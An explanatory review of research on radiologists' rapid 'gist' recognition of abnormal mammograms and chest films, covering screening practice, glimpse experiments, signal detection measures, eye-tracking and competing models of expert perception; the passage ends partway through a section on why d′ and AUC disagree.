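# Expert intuition and rapid pattern recognition in radiology and other fields: the gist account and its limits

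## How experts read medical images and how a glimpse is tested

Radiologists who have read many thousands of images of one kind can often judge whether a new one is abnormal after seeing it for half a second or less. Their judgments are better than chance but much less accurate than when they read at their own pace, and they often cannot say where in the image the abnormality is. Vision researchers use the word *gist* for what an observer takes in from a brief look at a whole image, before examining its parts. The *gist of the abnormal* is an expert's sense, from such a look, that a medical image shows disease. According to the leading account, practice teaches the visual system to register statistical properties of the whole image and associate them with disease.

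The idea began with anecdotes about films that simply "looked bad". Such stories prove little, because people may remember the hunches that came true and forget the rest. Wolfe, Evans and Drew (2018) raise this worry about their own subject in *The first moments of medical image perception*. Psychologists therefore tested such hunches in the laboratory, mostly with mammograms, which are X-ray pictures of the breast. Their results are hard to interpret without some idea of how radiologists read mammograms in a clinic.

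### Reading a screening mammogram

To make a mammogram, a radiographer presses the breast between two plates and takes low-dose X-ray images. The American Cancer Society's *Breast Cancer* defines a screening mammogram as one used to look for cancer in women who have no symptoms. A diagnostic mammogram follows up a symptom or suspicious finding. The standard set has four images, two of each breast: a craniocaudal view, taken from above, and a mediolateral oblique view, taken at a slant from the side. Many clinics now add or substitute digital breast tomosynthesis ("3D mammography"), in which software builds a stack of thin slices from many exposures.

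Fat looks dark on a mammogram, while the working tissue of the breast, the parenchyma, looks pale and forms a web of strands and patches that differs from woman to woman. Breast density is the amount of this pale tissue relative to fat. Readers are more likely to miss cancer in dense breasts, according to the National Cancer Institute's patient guide *Mammograms*. The signs they look for include masses, calcifications and architectural distortion. A mass, or lump, is more worrying if its outline is jagged than if it is smooth and round. Calcifications are white specks of calcium, usually harmless but sometimes a sign of cancer when small ones cluster in certain ways. Architectural distortion is a place where the strands pull out of their usual pattern, sometimes with no lump in view.

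Waite, Grigorian and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology*, divide diagnosis into four steps: noticing a finding, deciding that it is pathological, working out what kind of lesion it is, and naming the disease. A breast screening reader seldom needs to complete all four, because the task is to decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. In Britain the reader enters "normal" or "abnormal". In Norway two radiologists independently score each breast from 1 (no sign of cancer) to 5 (high suspicion), and a score of 2 or more from either sends the case to a consensus meeting. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, report that under this system 7.2% of examinations went to consensus in 2024. Of the women screened, radiologists recalled 3.2% and found cancer in 0.63%.

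Cancer is rare in every screening programme. *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (NHS England, 2026) reports 9.0 cancers per 1,000 women screened in England in 2024/25. *National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (Lee, Abraham and colleagues, 2023) reports 5.3 per 1,000 for ordinary 2D mammograms taken in the United States between 2011 and 2018. These rates can't be used to compare radiologists' skill, because screening intervals differ. England invites women every three years and Norway every two, so cancers have longer to grow between English visits. Recall rates differ far more. American radiologists recalled 10.3% of the women who had those 2D mammograms, and about one in nineteen of the recalled women had cancer, compared with one in five in Norway.

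Readers usually get through a mammogram quickly. Hovda and colleagues found a median of 25 seconds and a mean of 41 across about 438,000 Norwegian readings, after excluding any longer than ten minutes as probable interruptions. Partridge, Darker and colleagues (2024) timed whole batches for *How long does it take to read a mammogram?* and found that British readers averaged just under a minute for a 2D case and about two minutes for a 3D one. Readers take longer when they suspect cancer. In the Oslo trial covered by *Discordant and false-negative interpretations at digital breast tomosynthesis*, the median 2D reading took 25 seconds when the woman was healthy and every reader had scored her as clear, and 88 seconds when the reader correctly flagged a cancer. A 25-second reading allows about six seconds for each of four images, enough for perhaps twenty fixations, or pauses of the eye, on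 each, compared with one or two in a half-second glimpse.

### Scene gist in everyday vision

Everyone has an everyday version of this skill. Wolfe and colleagues give the example of turning a corner in an unfamiliar city and knowing at once that the place is an outdoor market, and perhaps whether it is worth exploring, before finding a stall that sells lunch.

In laboratory tests, viewers can tell natural scenes from man-made ones after seeing them for as little as 16 milliseconds (ms, thousandths of a second). Finer distinctions are harder. Skog, Schofield and Meese (2025), in *Performance and confusion effects for gist perception of scenes*, showed photographs for 100 ms, followed them with a patch of visual noise, and asked viewers to choose among fourteen labels such as "woods", "river", "highway" and "parking lot". Accuracy ranged from 46% to 83%, depending on the viewers and on whether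 the photographs were taken from the ground or the air, compared with 7% for guessing.

A glimpse also yields rough statistics about groups of objects, such as their average size, colour or tilt. Its limits are also well documented. People can often report that a picture contained an animal without knowing which animal it was or where it stood. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer*, distinguish information that guides where to look from information that only indicates what is likely to be present. A glance at a kitchen tells the viewer where a toaster is likely to be. A glance at a shelf of textbooks tells the viewer that a romance novel is unlikely to be there, but not where to look for one. One of the main disputes in this field is whether a radiologist's first impression is more like the glance at the kitchen or the glance at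 the bookshelf.

Some of this has to be learned. Wolfe and colleagues argue that people may be born with the ability to average the tilt of lines, but probably not with a definition of a bookshop or a gym. They think radiologists learn what a diseased breast looks like much as everyone learns what a bookshop looks like. They add that snap judgements of people by race or gender can feel the same as expert recognition, so the feeling of knowing at a glance is no evidence of being right.

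### One trial of a glimpse experiment

The procedure varies little between laboratories. In Raat, Farr and colleagues' *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* (2021), the radiologist sits before a medical display, and a white cross appears at the centre for 500 ms. A mammogram replaces it for another 500 ms. A mask, an image shown to stop further visual processing of the picture before it, then appears for 500 ms. In this study, the mask is the outline of the same breast filled with solid white. Finally, the radiologist uses a slider from 0 to 100 to mark how certain they are that the woman has breast cancer or will soon develop it. The rating has no time limit, and after a few practice trials the radiologist gets no feedback.

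Brennan and colleagues ran almost the same trial but asked whether the reader would recall the woman for further tests. In an earlier experiment that Wolfe and colleagues describe, 55 radiologists saw pairs of mammograms for between 250 and 2,000 ms, then had to mark the suspected location on a breast outline before giving the rating. This let the experimenters test separately whether readers knew something was wrong and whether they knew where it was. The experimenters left out calcifications because spotting a bright white dot in a flash would show little of interest.

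The short exposure is meant to prevent search. Only the centre of the retina, the fovea, gives sharp vision, and the eyes can point it at three or four places a second. The cross fixes the starting point. In 250 ms an observer gets essentially that one fixation, and in 500 ms one more at best, whereas two seconds would allow seven or eight. A flash does not entirely rule out deliberate search, though researchers sometimes conclude that it does, because attention can move without the eyes, and faster. Wolfe and colleagues put the rate at 20 to 40 letters a second when the letters are large enough to identify, so a reader might inspect several places in a half-second image without moving the eyes. A good score after a glimpse therefore does not prove that the reader used the whole image. Showing that requires further evidence, such as failure to locate the lesion, or success with images that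 contain no lesion.

The visual system keeps processing a picture for a moment after it vanishes, so a 250 ms image without a mask is in effect a longer one. A mask cuts this processing short by putting new input in the same place. How completely it does so depends on the mask, and a plain white breast shape, which lacks the texture of the tissue it replaces, may interrupt processing less than the noise that Skog and colleagues used. Readers can take as long as they like over the slider, so these experiments restrict what readers see but not how long they deliberate.

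The content of the images matters as much as the timing. Brennan and colleagues showed 200 single-breast mammograms in five groups of 40. One group showed biopsy-confirmed cancers, and another showed the contralateral breast, the one opposite a cancer. Two groups were priors, earlier mammograms that radiologists had read as normal from women later diagnosed with breast cancer. Only one of these two groups had signs visible in hindsight. The last group came from women who were still free of cancer two years later.

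### Hits, false alarms, d′ and AUC

Each trial leaves a rating and a known truth. The experimenter picks a cut-off, say 50, and counts every image rated above it as a call of "abnormal". Two proportions follow:

H (hit rate) = abnormal images called abnormal ÷ all abnormal images

F (false-alarm rate) = normal images called abnormal ÷ all normal images

In medicine, H is called sensitivity, the share of diseased cases called abnormal, and 1 − F is called specificity, the share of healthy cases called normal. Psychologists often use "sensitivity" to mean d′, defined below, so Raat and colleagues avoid the word. In the American 2D figures, radiologists recalled 103 of every 1,000 women, of whom 5.3 had cancer. They missed another 0.8 cancers that came to light within a year, so sensitivity was 5.3 out of 6.1, or about 87%. Radiologists also recalled about 98 of the 994 healthy women, so specificity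 was about 90%.

Neither number means much alone, since a reader who recalls everybody has a perfect hit rate. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell cases apart from the readiness to say "abnormal". It supposes that every image produces in the observer some amount of evidence for disease, a single quantity. Normal images produce amounts that follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Abnormal images produce a second curve of the same width, shifted upwards by a distance d′ (d-prime). The observer calls an image abnormal when the evidence passes a threshold k. Write z for the function that turns a proportion into its position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then z(F) = −k and z(H) = d′ − k, and subtracting one from the other removes the threshold:

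d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the observer demands, as the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the two curves:

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] ÷ 2

A positive c marks a cautious observer and a negative c a trigger-happy one.

A reader with 70% hits and 30% false alarms has a d′ of about 1.05 and a c of 0, since z(0.70) = 0.524 and z(0.30) = −0.524. If the same reader becomes stricter, moving c to 1, hits fall to 32% and false alarms to 6%. On a test set that is half abnormal, the share of correct answers drops from 70% to 63%, but d′ is still 1.05 because the reader can tell the cases apart as well as before. This is why glimpse studies report d′ rather than percentage correct. For comparison, the American sensitivity and specificity for ordinary 2D reading convert to a d′ of about 2.4.

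The two curves overlap in real screening. In a Dutch study, *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*, radiologists gave 40,829 readings a suspicion score from −100 to 100. Healthy cases clustered towards the low end and cancers tended towards the high end, but both appeared across the entire scale, so no cut-off could have separated them cleanly.

Ratings from 0 to 100 can be split at many cut-offs. Raat and colleagues used nine, from 10 to 90, and plotted H against F at each to produce a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A guesser's curve runs along the diagonal, and a better reader's bows towards the top left corner. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a random abnormal image gets a higher rating than a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Rating every image 20 points higher does not change the AUC, as long as no rating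 would go above 100.

Under the two-bell-curve model the two measures convert. The difference between one abnormal and one normal draw has mean d′ and standard deviation √2, and AUC is the chance that this difference is above zero:

AUC = Φ(d′ ÷ √2)

Φ is the cumulative bell curve, the inverse of z. For d′ = 1.05 this gives Φ(0.74), or about 0.77, so the reader with 70% hits and 30% false alarms would put a random pair of images in the right order about 77% of the time. The conversion assumes that the reader's evidence follows two bell curves. If it does, an ROC curve plotted in z units is a straight line. Raat and colleagues plotted theirs this way and got bent curves, so their readers' evidence may not follow bell curves. An AUC measured directly from the ratings does not need this assumption.

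### Why half the test images are abnormal

In their half-second condition, Raat and colleagues showed radiologists 60 abnormal and 60 normal mammograms and told them that half were abnormal. The 55 radiologists in the earlier experiment also saw a set that was half abnormal. In the study by Brennan and colleagues, only a fifth of the images came from healthy women, but each comparison was between those 40 images and 40 of one other kind.

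The reason is practical. At the Norwegian rate, 200 randomly chosen women would include one or two with cancer, too few to estimate a hit rate. Collecting 40 cancers that way would take more than 6,000 women. Readers in the Brennan experiment took 25 to 40 minutes to view 200 images, so each would have needed 13 to 21 hours to view that many. An even split between normal and abnormal images also makes the best use of a short session, because chance error in H and in F contributes about equally to the error in d′. The error is still large. With 20 abnormal images, a reader whose long-run hit rate is 70% can easily score 60% or 80% in one session.

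A test set in which half the cases are abnormal does not resemble clinical practice. Hit and false-alarm rates do not, by definition, depend on how common cancer is, but the chance that a case called "abnormal" is cancer depends on it heavily. On a half-abnormal set, a reader with 70% hits and 30% false alarms is right in 70% of the cases they call abnormal. Among 1,000 women at the English rate, the same reader would flag about 6 of the 9 with cancer and 297 of the 991 without it, so about one flagged woman in 48 would have the disease. The reader's behaviour may also change in the clinic, because readers shift their criterion when cancers become rare. Raat and colleagues asked their readers to be liberal in calling images abnormal, while radiologists at work recall between 2% and 10% of women.

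## The first second of looking and how it guides the eyes

Laboratory work on fast reading in radiology began with a question that the radiologist Harold Kundel recalls in *How To Minimize Perceptual Error and Maximize Expertise in Medical Imaging* (2007). A friend, an internist, asked him why one of the radiologists on his staff often had a diagnosis before the films were fully up on the lightbox. Kundel and his collaborator Calvin Nodine responded with an experiment, published in 1975. Ten radiologists saw ten normal and ten abnormal chest films for 200 ms each. The abnormal films included a pneumonia, a collapsed lung, a lung mass and a single small nodule (a round spot that may be a cancer). The radiologists detected 70% of the abnormal cases at 200 ms and 97% with unlimited time.

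Later summaries often report the 70% as overall accuracy. Wolfe and colleagues write that the experts classified 70% of the films correctly, which would include the normal ones. Kundel's figure is a hit rate, and his account gives no false-alarm rate. If the radiologists called 10% of the normal films abnormal, their d′ was about 1.8. If they called 40% abnormal, it was about 0.8. The experiment established that radiologists can get a good deal of information from a flash, but the 70% alone isn't enough to determine how much.

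The figure also depends on which abnormalities the experimenters chose. Kundel describes a similar 1988 experiment in which Oestmann and colleagues sorted lung cancers into obvious and subtle ones. In 250 ms, radiologists detected 70% of the obvious cancers but only 30% of the subtle ones. With unlimited time, they detected 98% and 74%. They did about as well in four seconds as with unlimited time.

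### Exposure time, visibility and distance from the gaze

Kundel and Nodine then worked with the psychologist Dennis Carmody to find out what limits a single look. In *Finding lung nodules with and without comparative visual scanning* (Carmody, Nodine and Kundel, 1981), they added an artificial nodule to copies of normal chest films and had four radiologists sort the films by how visible the nodule was. Three other observers then saw the films for 60 to 480 ms, followed by a patterned mask. Before each film, a cross marked the exact spot where any nodule would be, so the observers were already looking at the right place.

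Detection improved with exposures up to 180 ms, then levelled off at about 84% overall. At the longest exposure, observers caught all of the more visible nodules but only 53% of the least visible. The observers knew where to look and did not have to search, so the experiment measured how fast a person can judge one spot in central vision. Wolfe and colleagues are too generous in using these data to show how much a radiologist learns from the first glimpse of a film.

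The same three researchers tested peripheral vision in a separate experiment, published in 1980. Observers could detect some nodules 15 degrees from where they were looking, or about 17 cm on a film viewed from 63 cm, but accuracy fell with distance from that point.

Carmody and colleagues thought that more time at the right spot stops helping because the missing information lies elsewhere on the film. They tracked the eyes of four more radiologists during free search and counted how often the eyes left a nodule, moved at least 5 degrees away and came back. This happened with 19% of the nodules that the radiologists reported with high confidence and 83% of those they reported with low confidence. The radiologists seemed to be checking the suspicious spot against normal structures that can look like a nodule, such as rib ends and blood vessels. In an earlier study by the same group, radiologists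 who saw chest films in six separate pieces found as many nodules as they did on whole films but raised 37% more false alarms. So the rest of the film helps a reader dismiss harmless spots as well as notice dangerous ones.

### Swensson's two-stage model

Richard Swensson of Harvard Medical School put the idea of a fast first impression into mathematical form in *A two-stage detection model applied to skilled visual search by radiologists* (1980). In his model, practice gives radiologists an automatic filter that works across the whole film at once and picks out a few features. The radiologist then judges each one deliberately.

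Every feature on the film, whether a real abnormality or a harmless lookalike, has two values for a given reader. X is how strongly it stands out to the filter, and Y is how much it looks like disease once the reader attends to it. The reader reports the feature only if

X > C and Y > R

where C is the filter's cut-off and R is the reader's threshold for reporting. For lookalikes, X and Y each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For real abnormalities the curves sit higher, so each stage has its own d′. A correlation, r, between X and Y expresses how far the two stages rely on the same evidence.

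Swensson needed the model to explain an odd result. Eight radiologists read 27 chest films containing 47 subtle abnormalities and 82 normal features that resembled disease. In one condition they searched the films freely. In another, the experimenters pointed to each of the 129 features, named the alleged abnormality and asked whether it was real. The radiologists told real abnormalities from lookalikes considerably better when they had to search, even though pointing kept them from overlooking any of the features.

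To reproduce this, Swensson had to make the filter discriminate better than the deliberate evaluation that follows it. He gave it a d′ of 2.0 and a cut-off of 1.25, so it passes about 77% of the real abnormalities and 11% of the lookalikes. The other 23% of abnormalities never get a conscious look, however careful the reader is afterwards. On this account, much of a radiologist's skill is in the filter, which the radiologist cannot apply on request to a spot that someone else has chosen.

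The filter's d′ is inferred from the model's fit, though, because nobody can observe the filter directly. In another set of experiments, with simulated lung nodules, the model could not closely match the search results. It came closest when r was 0, which would mean that the properties that draw attention to a possible nodule are unrelated to those that convince the reader it is one. The two tasks also differed in more than search, as Swensson points out, because radiologists who search can decide what is worth reporting, while those asked directly must answer for every feature.

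### From first impression to decision

Kundel and Nodine developed their own account over three decades, first as the global-focal search model of 1987 and later as the holistic model. *The Holistic Processing Account of Visual Expertise in Medical Image Perception* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2017) reviews both alongside Swensson's. *Using Gaze-tracking Data and Mixture Distribution Analysis to Support a Holistic Model* (Kundel, Nodine and colleagues, 2008) gives the fullest version, in which a reading goes roughly as follows.

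When the image appears, the reader takes in the whole of it, mostly through peripheral vision, and compares it with schemas, which are remembered patterns of how normal and diseased images look. Kundel and Nodine call the places that depart from the expected pattern perturbations. The reader's eyes jump to one, and a few "checking fixations" bring it into sharp central vision. The reader makes a silent decision about it and moves on to the next.

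After checking the flagged places, the reader begins a discovery search of the rest of the image, following a route that depends on the task. Tiny calcifications can be anywhere in a breast, so the reader may sweep it in a regular pattern, whereas someone looking for a broken rib follows the anatomy. Peripheral vision keeps working during the search, and the reader may stop to check a new perturbation. Readers also return to the places they are inclined to report. In a final, reflective stage, the reader weighs up ambiguous features, which can take tens of seconds for each image.

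The models order broad and detailed analysis differently. In Swensson's model, a single pass through the filter comes before evaluation. In the global-focal model, the reader surveys the whole image again after each close inspection until the evidence seems sufficient. In the holistic model, the broad and detailed analyses run at the same time. Estimates of how long the first impression takes also differ. *Visual Search*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives 100 to 300 ms, while Kundel and colleagues' 2008 data suggest about 700 ms.

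Kundel and Nodine also proposed that training changes the order of events. A novice scans the image, looks at something and then detects the abnormality. An expert looks, detects it and scans afterwards.

### Eye movements of experts and trainees

Researchers recorded radiologists' search paths before any of these models existed. In one early study, radiologists examined chest films in a dim room by moving a spotlight over them while a camera filmed the light. Their paths varied widely. In 1972 Kundel and Paul La Follette directly recorded the eye movements of people ranging from first-year medical students to qualified radiologists as they looked at a chest film with a large patch of disease in one lung and a smaller one in the other. The first-year student spent much of the time on the heart and never scanned the smaller patch. The radiologist reached both patches within the first 16 fixations,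 broadly surveyed the rest of the film and stopped. The radiologist's path was the most efficient, but the third-year student also correctly diagnosed pneumonia.

Mammogram studies usually measure the time from the image appearing to the first fixation on the cancer. In *Nature of expertise in searching mammograms for breast masses*, Nodine, Kundel and colleagues (1996) compared mammographers, residents, technologists and laypeople, and the mammographers' eyes reached the masses fastest. A 2007 study by Kundel and colleagues followed the first few fixations of nine mammographers and trainees. The mammographers looked straight at the cancer on about half of the images, compared with 20% for most of the trainees.

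The 2008 paper pooled 400 such records from 19 readers at three sites. Kundel and colleagues fitted two bell curves to the times, one for a fast group (57% of the total) with a mean of 0.72 seconds and one for a slow group with a mean of 4.75 seconds. Readers reported 63% of the cancers they fixated early and 52% of those they fixated late. Kundel and colleagues concluded that the early detections happen before any scanning and so must come from an analysis of the whole image at once.

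The breakdown by site, which Kundel and colleagues also give, is less tidy:

| Site | Readers | Records | Mean time, fast group | Cancers reported after early fixation | Cancers reported after late fixation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 259 | 0.71 s | 68% | 39% |
| B | 6 | 53 | 0.62 s | 68% | 63% |
| C | 4 | 88 | 0.75 s | 44% | 65% |
| All | 19 | 400 | 0.72 s | 63% | 52% |

The advantage of early fixation comes almost entirely from site A, and it reverses at site C. Fitting two curves also does not prove that there are two processes. Cancers differ in size and contrast, so a single process could reach the easy ones early and the hard ones late, and the times would still cluster near the start and trail off. Chest films give even weaker support. Donovan and Litchfield (2013) called the mammogram result compelling evidence for two processing systems, but in their own study readers fixated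 only 33% of lung cancers within one second and 56% within two.

In *Time course of perception and decision making during mammographic interpretation* (Nodine and Mello-Thoms, 2002), three mammographers and six trainees each read 40 cases, half of them with a lesion. The mammographers found 71% of the lesions within 25 seconds, whereas the trainees found 46% within 40 seconds. Searching for longer turned up few new lesions and raised the risk of error. Nodine and Mello-Thoms attribute the early finds to global recognition, but 25 seconds is enough for an entire routine reading, so the result is weak evidence about the first second. The lesions found early may simply have been the conspicuous ones, an explanation that Sheridan and Reingold also raise.

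### Three predictions and how they fared

Sheridan and Reingold found the holistic accounts "somewhat vague and non-uniform", so they tested what the accounts have in common. All of them predict that the skill is specific to medical images, that experts use peripheral vision to process large regions at once, and that experts benefit from the initial glimpse.

There is strong evidence that radiologists' skill is specific to medical images. Radiologists are no better than other people at finding Waldo in a crowded drawing or remembering photographs of everyday scenes and objects, and expertise in chest films does not transfer directly to mammograms. The holistic model predicts this specificity, but so would almost any theory in which radiologists learn from experience, so the evidence does little to favour that model over its rivals.

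Much evidence suggests that radiologists use peripheral vision, but most of it is indirect. Radiologists do better with a whole film than with pieces of it, and better when a computer lets them see a larger area around their gaze. Compared with novices, experts make fewer fixations, make longer jumps between them, and reach abnormalities sooner. Their central vision covers only 15–20% of an image on average. But an expert could also skip most of a film by knowing where lung cancers usually turn up, without seeing anything useful in the periphery. Some results also conflict with this evidence. In one study of CT scans, experts made shorter jumps than novices, perhaps because they were holding their gaze in one place while scrolling through the scan's many slices.

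The benefit of the initial glimpse is harder to test. The whole film stays in view during ordinary reading, so a radiologist who quickly fixates on a cancer could be using information taken in at any time up to that moment. An experimenter has to separate the glimpse from what the radiologist sees afterward.

### Giving readers a preview

Litchfield and Donovan, in *Worth a quick look?* (2016), used a method from research on everyday scenes. The observer sees either a picture or a meaningless array of dots for 250 ms, then has up to 15 seconds to search the picture through a small window that moves with the eyes. The window shows only what is within 2.5 degrees of the point of gaze, so any benefit from the preview has to come from memory.

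Fourteen consultant radiologists and fourteen psychology students first searched photographs of places such as kitchens and streets for a named object. With a preview, the radiologists' eyes reached the object 1.3 seconds sooner and the students' eyes 1.6 seconds sooner.

The same people then searched chest X-rays for lung nodules. After a preview, the radiologists looked at the nodule about 0.8 seconds sooner, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The students looked at it 0.3 seconds sooner, which was well within chance. Radiologists found 70% of the nodules and students 46%. The preview did not improve the radiologists' accuracy, and it made the students' worse, with an average of 9.6 false alarms after a preview and 7.4 after the dots. Litchfield and Donovan suggest that the glimpse drew the students towards normal structures that look like nodules, which radiologists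 have learned to ignore.

The weak result with chest films may not count against the model, because every image was of the same kind and the observers already knew the layout, so a preview had little to add. Litchfield and Donovan therefore mixed chest, brain and bone images, which should have increased the benefit of a preview for experienced observers. They tested 19 experienced radiographers, some of whom also report on images, and 22 students. Every image contained one abnormality. The radiographers found 56% of the abnormalities with a preview and 59% without one, and the students found 28% and 32%. Neither group's eyes reached the target significantly sooner with a preview. In *Expecting the initial glimpse*, a sequel to *Worth a quick look?* that used everyday scenes, a preview still helped when observers searched repeatedly. That makes repetition a less convincing explanation for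 the weak result with chest films.

Sheridan and Reingold reply that the experiment removed more than the first glimpse. The global-focal and holistic models both allow global processing to continue throughout a reading. If it does, the small window blocked it during the search, with or without the preview. Readers also could not compare a doubtful spot with its surroundings, a check that Carmody and colleagues had recorded, and a hazy memory of the preview may have interfered. Work with everyday scenes fits this reply. Hillstrom, Scholey and colleagues (2012) found that when the scene stays fully visible, a preview improves the placement of the first one or two fixations, and after that observers rely on what they can currently see. With a window, the benefit lasted until at least the fourth fixation.

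The reply is reasonable, but a model in which global processing never stops is much harder to refute with a preview experiment than one in which the first glimpse matters most. The first-glimpse model made a risky prediction, which failed. Sheridan and Reingold suggest a better test, borrowed from chess research, in which experimenters vary the size of the window and measure how large it must be before a reader performs normally. If the holistic account is right, experts should need a larger window than novices, but only for medical images.

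In Litchfield and Donovan's study, radiologists who saw dots instead of a glimpse of the image before searching through a 5-degree viewing window still did much better than the students. Some of their advantage must therefore come from recognising a nodule once they are looking at it.

### Several looks in the first second

The main objection to the holistic reading of this evidence is that attention can visit several places before the eyes move. Wolfe and colleagues give a rate of 20 to 40 letters a second, at which attention could take in 14 to 29 letters in the 0.72 seconds that Kundel and colleagues' readers took to reach the cancer in the fast group. Patches of breast tissue are harder to judge than letters, so the real number is probably lower. Even so, a reader could compare a few places and then look straight at the worst-looking one, and the eye tracker would record an immediate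 jump to the cancer. Kundel and colleagues overlook this possibility when they infer that detection before scanning must come from a parallel analysis of the whole image.

Wolfe and colleagues accept that readers look selectively but argue that something has to direct their looks. When a reader searches for lung nodules, basic properties such as small, white and round are available across the whole film from the start, and they steer attention towards likely candidates. Knowledge of the layout also helps, and Wolfe and colleagues think it arrives very early, rather than in a late discovery stage as Kundel and Nodine supposed. On this view, information from the whole image guides attention throughout the search, not only before inspection begins.

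This view keeps the most useful part of the holistic model, the claim that peripheral information guides where experts look. It drops the stronger claim that experts recognise a cancer in one step, before attending to any part of the image. Time to first fixation cannot distinguish the two claims, because experts would look at cancers early if either were true.

In the experiment with 55 radiologists, those who saw a mammogram for two seconds scored about the same as those who saw it for 250 ms. This is some evidence against quick, covert inspection as the explanation for success in glimpse experiments, because more time should then have improved scores. But the readers couldn't say where the abnormality was, so whatever they were picking up was no use for guiding the eyes. Evans, Culpan and Wolfe (2019), in *Detecting the “gist” of breast cancer in mammograms*, suggest that there may be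 two types of global processing, one that guides a reader to a lesion, as Kundel and Nodine described, and another that signals an abnormal breast without giving any location.

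## Sensing an abnormality without knowing where it is

In the holistic model, an expert's first impression of an image guides the eyes to a suspicious place, so it must include at least a rough location. The gist account does not require one. When Karla Evans, Jeremy Wolfe and three colleagues published the experiment with 55 radiologists in 2013, they suggested that a hunch without a location could still be useful, because a reader who expects to find something may search more thoroughly. Much of the later debate has been about whether the readers in that experiment really had no idea where the abnormality was.

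### The two-pathway theory

In 2011 Wolfe, Võ, Evans and Greene proposed a theory of everyday vision that allows for this kind of hunch. *Visual attention in crisis* describes the puzzle that the theory answers. At a glance, people can see how a scene is laid out, or judge the average size of a group of circles or how happy a crowd of faces looks. Yet on one influential view, they must attend to objects one at a time just to combine each one's colour with its shape, and a glance is too short to attend to every circle or face. The theory therefore has two routes from the eye to conscious experience.

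Both routes begin with early vision, which registers basic properties such as colour, size, motion and tilt across the whole visual field at once. The selective pathway then takes in one or a few objects through a bottleneck. In an early version, sketched in lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, the basic properties control what gets through, so a person looking for something red attends to red things first. Attending to an object lets the viewer combine its properties correctly (the man's shirt is blue and his hair is red, not the reverse) and then recognise it. This pathway lets a viewer name things and point to them, but only a few at a time.

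The non-selective pathway has no such bottleneck. It covers the whole field and supplies the average and spread of basic properties and the rough layout of surfaces. From these the viewer can often infer what kind of scene it is. The pathway cannot combine the properties of one object or recognise that object. It keeps working while attention is elsewhere, so a person concentrating on one face still sees the rest of the room.

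Wolfe and colleagues illustrate the difference with two grids of letters. Anyone can see at a glance that one grid is more regular than the other. Almost nobody notices that the word "cancer" runs vertically down the regular one, because reading it takes selective attention. If the word appeared only in regular grids, people would learn with practice to suspect them, and would be right more often than chance before finding the word. Drew, Evans and colleagues, in *Informatics in radiology*, relate the radiologist's first impression to this everyday ability to take in a scene at a glance.

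The theory is consistent with radiologists sensing an abnormality without knowing where it is, but does not predict it. Information from the non-selective pathway can also guide the eyes, as the layout of a scene does. Experiments are needed to determine whether a radiologist's hunch includes a location.

*Demystifying visual awareness* also disputes the theory, arguing that scenes and sets of objects need no pathway of their own. On that view, peripheral vision encodes everything as summary statistics from the start, including what a person covertly attends to, so attention adds no information that the statistics lack. If peripheral vision summarises an image patch by patch, a radiologist who senses something odd should usually know roughly which patch it came from. Having no idea of the location would then be harder to explain than having only a rough one.

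### Radiologists, cytologists and untrained viewers

In 2013, Evans and Wolfe's group tested 55 radiologists and 38 cytologists, who examine cervical smears (Pap tests) for abnormal cells. The radiologists had 18 years' experience on average, and the cytologists had 21. The controls were 60 people with no medical training, 30 for each kind of image, who were given a short tutorial first.

The radiologists saw 100 pairs of mammograms, with the left and right breast side by side. Half the pairs showed a subtle mass or architectural distortion, averaging 18 mm across (range 10 to 48 mm). Some of the abnormal pairs were the images on which screening had found the cancer. Others were taken a year or two earlier, and a radiologist had read them as normal, although the lesion was visible in hindsight. The cytologists saw 120 photographs of smears, each with many cells. In the abnormal half, the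 abnormal cells took up 19% of the picture on average.

Everyone rated each image from 0 to 100 for abnormality. Before rating an image, fifteen of the radiologists, who saw every image for 500 ms, and all the cytologists had to click where they thought the abnormality was. The radiologists clicked on an empty outline of the breasts and the cytologists on a black screen.

To calculate d′, the experimenters counted every rating above 50 as a call of "abnormal". They summarise the result as a d′ of about 1 for the radiologists and 1.2 for the cytologists, and put ordinary unhurried reading of mammograms at 2.5 to 3. An unbiased reader with a d′ of 1 catches 69% of the abnormal cases and raises false alarms on 31% of the normal ones, compared with 89% and 11% at a d′ of 2.5. The untrained viewers had a d′ of about 0.25 with either kind of image, which was not reliably better than guessing.

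The experimenters also calculated the AUC at each exposure. The last column below gives the d′ corresponding to each AUC, assuming the evidence followed two bell curves.

| Readers | Exposure | AUC | d′ implied by the AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 250 ms | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Radiologists | 500 ms | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Radiologists | 750 ms | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Radiologists | 1,000 ms | 0.66 | 0.58 |
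| Radiologists | 2,000 ms | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Cytologists | 250 ms | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Cytologists | 1,000 ms | 0.77 | 1.04 |

Fifty-five radiologists is a large sample for this kind of research, but no exposure time had more than 20 in the main analysis, and the 750 ms condition had seven or eight. The paper is also inconsistent about group sizes. Its description puts 13 radiologists in the 250 ms condition, but its statistical tests imply 20.

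The table also qualifies a point in the argument about covert attention, Wolfe and colleagues' statement that a 250 ms glimpse is just about as good as two seconds. The AUC rose from 0.64 to 0.72, so the margin over chance grew by more than half. Between 250 ms and one second, the cytologists improved significantly, but the radiologists did not (p = 0.086). Readers achieved most of their margin over chance within 250 ms, but extra time did help, as it would if they were inspecting a few places one after another.

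### Why d′ and AUC disagree

A d′ of 1 normally corresponds to an AUC of about 0.76, but the radiologists' AUC was about 0.65 at every exposure up to a second. That is a large discrepancy for two summaries of the same ratings. The discrepancy is smaller for the cytologists, whose d′ of 1.2 should correspond to an AUC of 0.80.

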